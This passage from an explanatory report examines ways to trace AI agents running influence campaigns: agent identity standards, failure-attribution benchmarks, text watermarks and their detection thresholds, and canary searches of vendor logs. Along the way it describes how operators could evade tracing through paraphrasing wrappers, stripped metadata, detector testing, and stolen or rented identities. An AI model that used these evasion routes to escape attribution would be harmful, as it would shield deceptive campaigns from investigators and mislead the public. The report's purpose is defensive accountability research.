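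Work on identity is less settled. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) surveys what developers can use to secure agents today and sets an agenda for the remaining problems. NIST's concept paper considers OpenID Connect and several other existing standards. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing. In mid-November 2026, the project page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), still invited comments on the scope and feasibility of the work. The concept paper also limits the first phase to agents inside businesses and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which matter most for influence campaigns.

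In 2025 Chan and colleagues found no system for authenticating agents to each other that was comparable to the logins people use with online services. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to outside tools, relies on existing login standards, but it governs access to tools and doesn't record the path a message took.

Payment systems are further ahead than social media. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user authorises a transaction with a signed mandate, tied by a hash to the transaction's contents, and the system returns a receipt. Visa has a protocol that authenticates agents to merchants. These mechanisms closely resemble the delegation token and the log entry, so the obstacle to signed posts is probably not technical. A merchant loses money on a purchase that nobody authorised, while a social media platform loses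 much less when it can't tell who ordered a post.

### Labels on AI-written text

Content credentials attach signed claims about a piece of content's origin to the content itself. The best-known standard for them is C2PA. A claim can point to an agent's identifier, and a vendor could attach such a claim to everything its model writes. But metadata is easy to strip, and text is especially likely to lose it because people and agents usually copy the words without the file. A watermark instead embeds a signal in the words themselves.

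Laws on marking AI output mostly require disclosure that AI was involved, not who was behind the message. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to inform people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark generated text in a machine-readable way. Chan and colleagues point out that people who know they are dealing with an AI system may still not know which one, and their 2025 paper suggests that the notice could include identifiers. China's labelling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, go a little further by requiring visible labels as well as hidden labels in a file's metadata that identify the company providing the AI service. In the tap-water example, that company would be the vendor, and the hidden label would be lost once A pasted the story into a post.

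### Complete logs still need interpretation

Even if every agent signs every entry and every copy keeps its history, the investigator may still not know who is to blame. Suppose A had written only that two children were ill and that officials were testing the water, B's summary had left out the testing, and C's translation had stated that the water was the cause. The log would trace the message to A, but the false claim would have come from the changes B and C made.

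*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI systems handle a similar problem in software debugging. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The task is to identify which agent made the decisive error and at which step. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if there are several, the earliest counts. Three human experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 annotations and were at first unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own.

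*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) improved on the original results by changing how the model reads the log. One agent turns the log into a graph showing what each step inherited from earlier steps. Another starts near the failure and follows the links backwards, checking the raw log before it attributes the failure to an earlier step.

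Task failures are an imperfect stand-in for influence campaigns, which may work exactly as their operators intended. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match because its questions also cover actions that succeeded. Its benchmark, A3Bench, has 1,396 questions, such as which rule an action was based on or where a piece of information in the action came from. The system being tested has to find the source and the steps that carried it forward.

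| Test | Right agent | Exact step or source | All intermediate steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, best results in the 2025 paper that introduced it | 53.5% | 14.2% | Not tested |
| Who&When, Bakish and colleagues in August 2026, automatically built systems | 71.2% | 55.2% | Not tested |
| Who&When, Bakish and colleagues in August 2026, hand-built system | 63.8% | 29.3% | Not tested |
| A3Bench in September 2026, system by Liu and colleagues | Not tested | 64.5% | About 30% |

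The best general-purpose model that Liu and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the right source 60.4 percent of the time. Stronger models existed by then, and scores on Who&When have risen since the benchmark appeared, which suggests that they will keep improving. A provenance log might also help. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not what it received, and Bakish and colleagues expect the task to be easier with the inputs included. The log would need to store the texts themselves, because a text can't be recovered from its hash.

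For now, investigators can use these systems to decide where to look first. An error rate of around three in ten is far too high for an accusation, and the test logs came from agents that weren't trying to mislead anyone. Liu and colleagues warn that their results don't assign responsibility to individuals and should support human judgement rather than replace it.

### Operators who will not register

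The obvious objection is that people who run deceptive campaigns won't sign up for a system designed to identify them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) avoids this problem by tracing agents through vendors, which doesn't require universal registration. Supporters of identifiers reply that platforms could make access depend on registration, either by refusing agents without identifiers or by restricting what they can do.

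The 2024 paper recommends the milder version, in which agents without identifiers keep their access to services, but a service could limit how often they use it, at least for consequential actions such as moving money or contacting people. Secure web connections spread in a similar way. Browsers began to warn users about sites that hadn't adopted them, which put those sites at a disadvantage even though nobody forced every site to switch.

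Limits on unregistered accounts can make a campaign harder to run even if it never registers. If a platform allowed each unregistered account five posts a day, a campaign that wanted 1,000 daily posts would need 200 accounts. Each account would give investigators another creation date and connection to compare.

A platform can enforce such a requirement only if it knows which accounts belong to agents. LKM's fake commenters on X posed as people, so a rule for unregistered agents would not have applied to them in practice unless X had already identified them as agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, makes the same point about ordinary consumers. Many give an agent their own login, which may make it hard for the service to tell the agent from the person. Tests that ask users to prove they are human are unreliable and getting worse as AI improves.

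A platform could close this gap by requiring every account, human or not, to show that a real person stands behind it. That would also make it harder for one person to pose as a crowd. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. But this requirement would cover people as well as agents, so it would affect whistleblowers and dissidents as well as influence firms. The reply to the objection is therefore strong for services that deal only with agents, but much weaker for the social media platforms where most campaigns take place.

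### Stolen and rented identities

An operator can also get past a registration rule by using someone else's identity. The simpler way is to steal it, which already happens with ordinary credentials, such as the stolen AI access key that attackers used for three weeks. According to NIST, such keys are weak evidence of identity because anyone who obtains one can use it, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

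A token that expires within hours is less useful to a thief than a key that works for years, and the rightful owner can revoke it. Some protocols also require the agent to prove that it holds a secret key, so a copied token is useless without that key. Neither measure helps if the attacker takes over the agent itself, because the agent will then sign whatever the attacker wants. A thief may even choose a victim in order to frame them. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on identifiers could lead to false accusations against innocent users, who may lack the expertise to show what went wrong. They advise investigators not to treat an identifier as the only or conclusive evidence.

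Renting an identifier is harder to prevent because the owner cooperates. The 2024 paper suggests that people may hesitate to lend an identifier, since the borrower could ruin its reputation, but it compares the problem to adults buying alcohol for minors. Reputation won't deter a company whose business is lending identities. A firm like BBS, which sold access to its fake accounts, could register its agents in its own name and keep its clients out of the record.

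The owner of an identity may not know that it is for rent. One of Dark Clark's unwitting local employees could have registered an agent in good faith, with a genuine identity document and a valid signature on every token. The credentials would have led to that employee and no further. Even so, an investigator could have questioned a real person who knew who had hired them and how they were paid.

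## The view that AI-written text should carry a watermark

A watermark requires only the vendor to take part, whereas identifiers and signed logs work only if operators and relays do. The vendor adds the watermark while the model writes, as a pattern in the choice of words, so unlike metadata it stays with the text when someone copies it into a post.

A vendor can already find its own output by searching its records for matching text. Watermarks matter more to everyone else, because a detector works without those records or the model. If Claude's text had carried a watermark in 2025, a journalist with a detector could have found that one vendor's model had helped write articles for LKM's supposedly independent newsrooms. Honest newsrooms also use AI, so this would have justified an investigation but not proved that there was a campaign.

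### How a green-list watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed changing the scores slightly before the draw:

1. A program combines a key with the preceding token, or the preceding few, to produce a number.
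2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random, but anyone with the key can repeat it. The green list contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, written γ.
3. It adds a small constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token as usual.

The lists change with the preceding text, so a word that is green in one sentence may be red in the next.

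The boost has the most effect when more than one next word is plausible. With δ = 2, a value the paper uses, each green token's weight in the draw is multiplied by about 7.4. Suppose the model is equally likely to continue "The weather today was cold and" with "overcast" or "grey". If only "grey" is green, its probability rises from 50 to 88 percent. But if one word has a 99.9 percent probability, as "Obama" might after "Barack", its probability stays above 99 percent even when it is red and every alternative is green. Names, fixed phrases and exact facts therefore carry little of the watermark.

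The detector uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts how many tokens are green. A person who has never seen the lists will pick green tokens about as often as chance predicts, which is a share γ of the time. If G of the T tokens in a text are green, the test calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over the expected number. The bottom is the standard deviation, or how far the count typically varies by chance. With γ = 0.25, an unwatermarked text of 400 tokens (about 300 words) should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √75, or about 8.7. If the detector finds 200, the surplus is 100 and z is about 11.5.

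### Where to set the threshold

Kirchenbauer and colleagues count a watermark as present when z is above 4, which the 400-token example would reach at 135 green tokens. At this threshold, the test has a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. In their experiment with 200-token texts and γ = 0.5, it detected 98.4 percent of watermarked texts. Most of the texts it missed had given the model little choice of words, typically because they were passages it had memorised.

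Short posts are harder, as these cases with γ = 0.25 show:

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article without a watermark | 400 | 100 | 108 | 0.9 |
| Watermarked article | 400 | 100 | 200 | 11.5 |
| One watermarked post | 30 | 7.5 | 15 | 3.2 |
| Ten watermarked posts, tested together | 300 | 75 | 150 | 10.0 |

Half the tokens are green in all three watermarked cases, but the single post falls below the threshold. An investigator can solve this by testing several posts together, provided something other than their scores already suggests that they belong together. Pooling the ten highest-scoring posts out of thousands would produce a high score even if people had written them all.

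Repetition can also distort the test's result. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article gains a green token each time it repeats the name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. This matters for influence campaigns, whose posts tend to repeat names and slogans.

The choice of threshold matters even more when a platform scans everything. A platform that tests a million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 30 of them at a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, but 10,000 at a rate of 1 percent. OpenAI uses a 1 percent target for textGrain, the watermark it announced in October 2026. Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules* that, at that rate, the detector caught about 80 percent of 200-token passages and 95 percent of 400-token ones in a test on answers to psychology questions.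 A 1 percent rate may be acceptable for choosing which accounts to examine, but it is much too high for accusing someone on the basis of a single post.

### SynthID-Text and the watermarks now in use

A green list makes some words more likely than the model would have made them. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (*Nature*), can avoid this by running a small tournament for each token. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) sets out the procedure. In a two-round version, the program first draws four candidates from the model's own probabilities, such as "grey", "overcast", "grey" again and "wet". It uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate a separate score for each round. It then splits the candidates into two pairs and keeps the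 one with the higher first-round score from each. Of these two, the one with the higher second-round score goes into the text.

A likely word enters the tournament more often, so it wins more often. With two candidates per match, every word keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys. The detector recalculates the scores for each word in a text and averages them. Watermarked text scores higher because its words won their tournaments. Matches with more candidates strengthen the watermark but distort the choice of words. According to Nature Asia, an evaluation on about 20 million Gemini responses suggested that the version without distortion did not lower quality.

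The original paper also proposed training a detector on sample texts to estimate the probability that a text is watermarked. *TextSeal* (2026) found that this detector performed much worse on kinds of text it hadn't been trained on, and used a z-score instead. An investigator looking at political posts in Swahili should therefore check which texts were used to measure the detector's error rate.

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes Gemini's app and website as the first real-world use of a language-model watermark. The paper found no sign of that watermark, SynthID-Text, in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, the interface that lets other software call the model. This was consistent with Google's account. Search Engine Journal reports that in 2026 Google still described the watermark as covering text from the app and website.

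Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text that the company adopted to comply with the EU's AI Act. Claude models launched in the EU from August 2, 2026 carry the watermark from the start, and the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* shows that it had been added to older models by November. The watermark applies worldwide, in both the API and the chat app, so it covers agents that operators build on these models.

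OpenAI's coverage is narrower. Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*, a Romanian report, says that textGrain covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, but is off by default for API customers, who can switch it on for some models. This is a serious gap for tracing influence campaigns, because an agent that posts by itself usually reaches its model through an API. In the tap-water example, the original story would carry a watermark if the marketing firm used Claude, but probably not if it used OpenAI's API.

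### Marking meaning instead of words

All of these watermarks depend on exact words, so rewriting weakens them. Sentence-level watermarks put the pattern into the meaning of each sentence instead. SemStamp, an early example, converts each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. It then uses the preceding sentence to decide which region of possible meanings is green, and steers the model towards a sentence in that region. Replacing a few words with synonyms will probably leave the sentence in the same region.

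This design still depends on the order and boundaries of sentences. If an editor splits one sentence in two, the sentence after it has a new predecessor, and the detector looks for it in the wrong region. *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the chain with one long secret sequence of bits. The model drafts several candidates for each sentence. The program reads a few bits from the meaning of each candidate and keeps one that matches the next part of the sequence. The detector tries joining and splitting sentences in the text it receives, then looks for the best alignment with the secret sequence.

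Watermarking the meaning of sentences takes more computing than ordinary generation because the model writes several drafts of every sentence. A bigger problem for social media is that a text has far fewer sentences than tokens. If the watermark favors a quarter of all meanings at each step, both sentences of a two-sentence post by a human would have favored meanings one time in 16, so no result on a post that short could be strong evidence.

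### What a watermark can identify

OpenAI and Anthropic use what researchers call zero-bit watermarks, which can be present or absent but carry no further message. A positive result identifies the vendor whose key matched, or the model if the vendor uses a separate key for each one. That is enough to answer only the first of the four questions about the tap-water story. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation, and Antena 3 reports the same of OpenAI's.

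Anthropic says a positive result means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. If Claude translates a person's writing, the translation carries the full watermark, because Claude chose every word. A positive result on D's post would therefore identify only D's vendor. A negative result means little, because the text may be too short, too heavily edited or the work of an unmarked model.

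A multi-bit watermark could carry an account number. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) adapts SynthID-Text to do this, and *ArcMark* (2026) aims to fit several bytes into a text without changing the model's average word choices. Reading the number reliably takes a fairly long text. Numbering a billion accounts takes 30 bits. In a simple scheme, the program would split the vocabulary in half at each step and boost one half to write a 1 or the other to write a 0. A 400-token text would leave about 13 tokens for each bit. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues split the vocabulary equally in an experiment, about 80 percent of tokens came from the boosted half. If the detector takes a majority vote among 13 such tokens, it will misread a given bit 0.7 percent of the time, but across 30 bits it will make at least one mistake in nearly one text in five. In a 1,000-token text,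 that risk falls well below 1 percent.

Errors in a watermark that encodes an account are also worse than errors in a zero-bit watermark, which can at most point to the wrong company. One misread bit could point to a stranger's account. Designers can add spare bits to catch errors, but the watermark then needs even more text.

Alternatively, a vendor could give each account its own key and test a suspicious text against all of them. With a million accounts and a threshold of 4, about 30 innocent accounts would match any given text by chance. To bring the overall false positive rate back down, the vendor would have to raise the threshold to about 6.5, and a text would need to be roughly two and a half times as long to reach it.

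A watermark that encodes the customer's account would mark every customer's writing, including that of a whistleblower who used the model to polish a complaint. It would also lead investigators only to the account, which might be stolen or rented. A zero-bit watermark, which shows only that a particular vendor's model produced the text, is probably most useful to an investigator for deciding which vendor to ask for records.

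### Who holds the key

In a study of ways to mark AI-written text, the European Commission (2026) included among its requirements that a mark be easy for people to verify and hard for outsiders to learn and forge. These two aims conflict because both depend on who has the key.

Vendors currently keep their keys secret and decide who may use their detectors. Anthropic has opened its detector to eligible regulators, police forces, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, as well as to companies that must check their own output. OpenAI admits only approved researchers and expert organisations for now, partly because of the detector's limitations, according to a company statement quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch*. An investigator who doesn't know which model wrote a post would have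 to ask each vendor, because Anthropic's key can't detect OpenAI's watermark.

Secrecy also means that outsiders must trust the vendor's account of its own watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to check whether Claude was watermarked without having the key. The model had to choose repeatedly among four words after different strings of digits, since a keyed watermark should shift the choice depending on what comes before it. Ten versions of the test found no shift on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was marked. A redesigned version found a shift on Fable and none on two Claude models that were then unmarked. But Fable had refused 44 percent of the requests, and the refusals clustered around certain digits, so the result was inconclusive under rules fixed in advance. An unmarked open-weight model also showed a shift about as large. After Anthropic marked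 the other two Claude models, one of them developed a shift of the same size, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation but doesn't prove it.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed their detector so that a vendor could publish it, which would let any newspaper or platform test a post without asking permission. Two investigators who disagreed could run the same test on the same text. But a campaign's operators could also run it to see whether their posts still carried the watermark, and a published key would make the watermark easier to forge. A vendor could instead keep the key secret and test text for the public, though operators could still submit their posts. Restricting access to approved organisations reduces that risk, but leaves a local reporter dependent on someone else's detector.

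## The view that model vendors should search their records on request

A watermark can point an investigator to a vendor, but to find one account among millions, the vendor needs something to search for. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron et al., May 2026) proposes that investigators plant distinctive content, called a canary, where a suspect agent will read it. If the agent passes the canary to a hosted model, the vendor's log will contain it alongside the account that made the call.

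A canary enters the model in the text the agent reads, so it still works however thoroughly the agent rewrites what it publishes. Later rewriting can weaken a watermark, because the watermark is in the model's output. The operator may also not know that anyone is investigating.

### What the victim sees and what the vendor sees

The people an agent deceives can see its posts but not the account that pays for its model. The vendor can see the account, the prompts and the replies, but not what the agent does with the replies. In the tap-water example, a worried parent has D's post, and D's vendor has a session in which a model retold a translated story in the voice of a local resident, but nothing connects the two. The parent could report that "some agent" is frightening the town, but the vendor couldn't search for that. To compel disclosure, investigators would have to know which vendor to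 ask and roughly which session to ask for.

All of this applies only when a vendor hosts the model, which includes open-weight models run on rented services. If an operator runs a model on their own machines, there is no vendor log to search.

American investigators have already asked for a somewhat similar search. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, describes the first known federal warrant for OpenAI's user data. The suspected administrator of several child abuse sites had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and had shared some of his prompts and the answers. Investigators used the warrant to ask OpenAI who had entered the prompts, and the company apparently replied with a spreadsheet. According to a Polish report, Infor.pl's *Masz AI w telefonie?*, one prompt was about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*,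 and investigators didn't need OpenAI's data in the end because the suspect had revealed enough about himself in conversation. They had prompts to search for because he happened to share them, whereas a canary would have given them searchable text even if he hadn't.

### How the search works

Victims could not send requests to a vendor themselves. They would report to an authority, such as a police force, that the vendor has already registered and whose requests it can check and audit. The search then has four steps:

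1. The authority judges from the reports whether the operator is likely to filter what the agent reads. It chooses canaries to suit, plants them and notes the time.
2. It asks the vendor to search. It may not know which vendor hosts the model, so it may have to ask several.
3. The vendor looks for the canaries in sessions that were active around that time.
4. If it finds them, the vendor either deals with the account itself, for example by warning the operator, or gives the account's details to the authority where the law allows.

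Planting canaries is easy when the agent answers messages, because the authority can write to it. Otherwise the authority has to guess where the agent will go next and leave canaries there, with a trigger that records when something reads them. Guessing is easy if the agent harasses one person, but much harder if it picks new targets by type. In an influence campaign, a platform could add canaries to threads that the suspect accounts follow.

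Companies already sell decoys for AI agents. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) announces a product that exploits how doggedly agents pursue their objectives. Such a decoy alerts a network's owner to an intruding agent, but only the model vendor's log can connect the agent to an account. Chocron and colleagues did not fully test the guessing step. They planted canaries in pages they controlled and gave those pages to agents, so nobody yet knows how often an investigator would pick the right thread.

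### Canaries made of words and of meaning

A lexical canary is an exact string, such as a case number in a message or an invented ISBN at the foot of a web page. The vendor finds it by searching its records for the same characters. This is enough when the operator isn't trying to hide, because the agent normally passes on the text it reads without changing it.

A careful operator can use a program, called a wrapper, to paraphrase everything the agent reads before it reaches the vendor's model. For this case the paper proposes semantic canaries, which are patterns of meaning, style or structure. An investigator who writes to the agent might repeatedly add remarks in parentheses, or say what a thing isn't before saying what it is. On a web page, the pattern could be a sales layout with a countdown and low-stock warnings. A trained classifier then searches the vendor's logs for these patterns.

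Plenty of innocent people write in parentheses. The authority therefore plants several properties, k of them, and the vendor counts a session as a match only if it finds at least m. Suppose each property turns up by chance in 10 percent of unrelated sessions, independently of the others. If the authority plants five and requires four, an innocent session can match in two ways:

- exactly four properties: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
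- all five: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

Together that is 0.00046, or about 4.6 false matches among 10,000 sessions. Planting nine properties and requiring seven to match reduces that to about 0.03 false matches. The stricter rule need not miss more marked sessions. If each planted property has an 80 percent chance of surviving the wrapper and being recognised, both rules find the marked session about 74 percent of the time.

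| Rule | False matches among 10,000 innocent sessions | Marked sessions found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 5 | 4.6 | 74% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03 | 74% |

*Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, a small unsigned experiment, also found that planting more properties helped. It used 200 synthetic chats and simple keyword lists instead of a classifier. With two properties planted and both required for a match, the search found 47.5 percent of the marked chats after paraphrasing. Planting a third while still requiring two raised this to 78.5 percent, but requiring all three lowered it to 32 percent. None of the 200 unmarked chats matched when at least two properties were required, though a sample that small can't rule out a false positive rate of around 1 percent.

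### Why removing canaries harms the agent

An operator who knows about the method could try to strip anything that might be a canary. Chocron and colleagues therefore plant what they call utility-bearing canaries, which the agent needs for its work. For example, an agent breaking into a server has to read filenames, so a canary in a filename is hard to discard. The operator can't tell whether a message came from an investigator or an ordinary victim, so the wrapper has to strip the same kinds of content from everything the agent reads.

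Each possible canary must therefore pass for ordinary content in its setting, and the agent must perform worse without it. None should be much easier to remove than the others, or the operator would remove that one first. Each must also be uncommon enough in unrelated sessions, which rules out an angry tone, for instance, because it would match far too many.

The authority then picks from the set at random and keeps its choice secret. Suppose the set has 50 canaries, the authority plants 25, and the vendor requires 18. The operator knows all 50 but not which are in use, and the wrapper removes 8 of them. If the vendor recognises every canary that survives, the search fails only when all 8 were among the planted ones, which happens about 0.2 percent of the time. (The paper's approximation gives 0.38 percent.)

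If the wrapper removes 20 of the 50 canaries, the search fails about 93 percent of the time. The authority could respond by requiring only 5, since at least 5 would always be left, but more innocent sessions would then match. The operator would also have removed 40 percent of the set from everything the agent reads, and how much that hurts depends on the agent's job.

### What the tests found

The paper tests the method on agents that talk to people, read web pages and attack computer systems. The conversations were synthetic one-to-one chats and forum threads, built from 21 innocent scenarios and 21 malicious ones, which included scams and fake forum personas. For the web test, the researchers planted canaries in 10,000 real English pages. The third test used 15 hacking challenges, in which an agent had to find a hidden string on a vulnerable website. These are the results for semantic canaries:

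| Test | Rule | Found without a wrapper | Found after rewriting | Innocent sessions matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-to-one chats | 7 of 20 | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 3 of 5 | Nearly 100% | 82% | None of about 7,000 |
| Hacking challenges | 1 of 5 | 100% | 100% | Nearly none |

Lexical canaries worked almost perfectly in conversation until a wrapper paraphrased the messages. Only about 20 percent then survived, even though the wrapper had instructions to preserve reference codes. An appendix to the paper gives a survival rate of around 60 percent, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. At either rate, a single code is too fragile to rely on when an operator rewrites incoming messages.

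Many agents clean up a web page before their model sees it, which can remove a canary even when the operator isn't hostile. When a language model did the cleaning, an invented ISBN in the visible text got through 84.5 percent of the time, but a code in a hidden form field got through only 1.5 percent of the time. Canaries should therefore go where a human reader would also see them.

At the 1 percent false positive rate in the chat test, a search window with 10,000 active sessions would produce about 100 innocent matches alongside the one the authority wants. Chocron and colleagues would have the vendor rank the matches and pass a short list to human reviewers, and they don't propose automatic enforcement. The web result is much better, with no false matches among 7,000 pages, but the true rate could still be about 4 in 10,000.

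Marked forum threads were harder to identify than marked chats, and the results show that the arithmetic above is too optimistic. The researchers tuned each detector to raise a false alarm on about 1 percent of unmarked threads. If those alarms were independent, four or more of the 20 detectors would raise one on the same thread in only about 4 threads in 100,000. But the vendor had to require 13 of 20 to bring false matches down to about 1 percent, and the search then found only 73 percent of the marked threads. Either the false alarms cluster or the detectors' false-alarm rates were well above 1 percent. Long threads give people room to show many habits of style by accident. Influence campaigns take place in long public threads, so the forum figures are probably the better guide here.

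The conversation test also relied on a single small open-weight model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, to write the conversations, insert the canaries and do the paraphrasing, and the detector read that same model's internal activity. The paper calls for tests that use different model families for these parts.

### How much an operator loses by filtering

The best evidence that filtering hurts the agent comes from the hacking challenges. When a wrapper that knew the planted codes tried to remove them, the agent succeeded in 4 of 45 attempts, down from 23. Codes in filenames still reached the model 77 percent of the time, and codes in hidden form fields 50 percent. An operator who filtered this way to avoid being traced would have lost most of the agent's usefulness and still often failed to keep the codes out.

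Performance fell less in the test with semantic canaries, where a paraphrasing wrapper reduced the solve rate from 42 to 31 percent. The vendor could still identify every session in that test, so the operator accepted a lower solve rate for little benefit.

An agent that retells stories needs much less of what it reads than one that is breaking into a server. D has to keep the claim about the tap water, but it could drop every parenthesis and stray reference number in the thread and still do its job as well. Investigators would have to tie the canary to something D needs, such as a detail of the story that it is likely to repeat. A platform or police force that did this would be adding to a false story to trace it, which is hard to justify when real residents are reading the same thread.

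### What a search costs the vendor

The vendor searches only the sessions active around the time of planting, so the size of its whole archive doesn't affect the search time. In tests on 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, the time for an exact search rose in proportion to the number of sessions. Models store text as numbered tokens, and searching these directly was about twice as fast as searching the characters. A large vendor would have far more sessions in that period, but it could split them among many machines.

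Semantic canaries require more preparation. The vendor must run a classifier over every session in the window and keep either the text or the model's internal activity until a request arrives. Vendors already run similar lightweight classifiers on live traffic for safety checks.

### Tracing the tap-water story

Suppose the police plant canaries in a thread that D reads. The search finds the account behind D, because D's model call contains the canaries, but it doesn't find A's account, because A never read the thread. This may be all the police need if the marketing firm runs the whole chain, but if D belongs to a stranger, they have identified someone who repeated a story and may have done nothing wrong.

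They would then have to work backwards from D, whose log should contain C's translation as D received it. That could lead them to the account that posted the translation. To find who runs C, they could plant new canaries in something C reads and send a new request, perhaps to a different vendor. They would need another search to find who runs B. If each search succeeds 73 percent of the time, as in the forum test, and the searches are independent, all four would succeed only 28 percent of the time.

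The last search may not be possible, because a canary works only if the agent reads it, and A might take instructions only from the firm and never look at replies. The vendor would then have to use output matching instead. For the same reason, canaries can't trace an agent that has stopped running, so they wouldn't help police who learn of the tap-water story a month after the accounts stopped posting.

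A match also proves less in a public thread than in a private conversation. A journalist's AI research assistant might read the same thread at the same time, and its session would contain the same canaries. The tests don't cover this case, because they measured false positives in sessions that never received the canaries. The vendor could reduce the risk by checking whether the matching session also produced D's post. Even then, it would have found only one session of what may be a much larger campaign. Chocron and colleagues say investigators would have to combine many such results to see the whole campaign.

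### Whether the records will still exist

The method fails if the vendor keeps no log. Some of OpenAI's business customers have "zero data retention" agreements. The company said in June 2025, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison, that it never stores these customers' prompts or the answers. If an influence firm obtained such an agreement, OpenAI would have none of the firm's prompts or answers to search later.

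For other customers, timing is the main issue. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2025) promises to preserve a user's data for up to 90 days on a valid request, and for another 90 if the authority asks again. Without a request, it might not keep the records. An authority that uses canaries knows in advance when the relevant session will happen, so it can prepare its request, but it can't name the user whose data the vendor should preserve. A vendor that received the canaries beforehand could check for them as prompts arrive instead of storing everyone's sessions, although its contracts with customers might not allow such checks.

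### Vendors that can or must refuse

The protocol assumes that the vendor will search honestly and won't warn the operator. OpenAI's published rules don't fit the protocol well. OpenAI requires that a legal request identify the account "unambiguously", but a canary is meant to find an account that nobody can identify yet. OpenAI also notifies users before disclosing their data unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional, so the authority would often need a secrecy order as well.

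The warrant in the child abuse case suggests that OpenAI may interpret its rule flexibly when the text is distinctive enough to point to one person. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that a company that can find one account from a prompt can presumably list every account that entered it. She also argues that US law already requires a warrant for both prompts and answers.

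Requests take longer when they cross borders. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company and most others through an American one. A foreign authority can sometimes get data directly, but otherwise has to go through a treaty or another government-to-government channel. If French investigators planted a canary for D, they wouldn't know which of the two companies held the account, and might have to approach both. They would then have to do the same for C and B, possibly with vendors in other countries. Britain has no specific law on how AI companies hand over data, according to TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree*. Getting permission for a search that takes minutes could take months, and the log may have been deleted by then.

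### Abuse by the authorities

A tool that finds the account behind an influence campaign's agent would also find the account behind a dissident's agent. A government could plant canaries in an opposition forum and ask vendors which users' assistants had read them. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge the danger of surveillance and retaliation. They would limit requests to bodies with proper standing, require a legal process and an audit log, and have the vendor review each case before identifying anyone.

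These safeguards work best against a rogue officer or a private party posing as one. They do less against a repressive state, whose police can legally make the request and whose courts will approve it. The main protection would then be the vendor's review, which depends on the vendor's willingness to refuse a government in a country where it does business.

Democracies face a milder version of the problem. Police in the United States have used "geofence" warrants to ask Google for everyone whose phone was near a certain place at a certain time. Pfefferkorn recounts that after Google began to comply, these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the country, and that Google later changed how it stored location data and could no longer answer them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining such data is a search under the Constitution,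 but it left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in that case was specific enough, according to *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

A canary request could fall on either side of that line. A random code sent to one agent in a private message should match one account, much as the suspect's odd prompts did. A search for habits of style planted in a busy thread could return the accounts of a hundred strangers, and a reviewer would have to choose among them. Courts would have good reason to approve a search for the code more readily, but a careful operator's wrapper is also more likely to destroy the code.

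## The view that behaviour reveals the source

A canary works only if an investigator plants it in time and a vendor agrees to search for it. Behavioural fingerprints, which are unintended patterns in how an agent acts or writes, might make both steps unnecessary. An operator can have the text rewritten, withhold identifiers and use a model without a watermark, but the agent still has to open pages, call tools, recover from errors and choose what to answer. It tends to do these things in a distinctive way.

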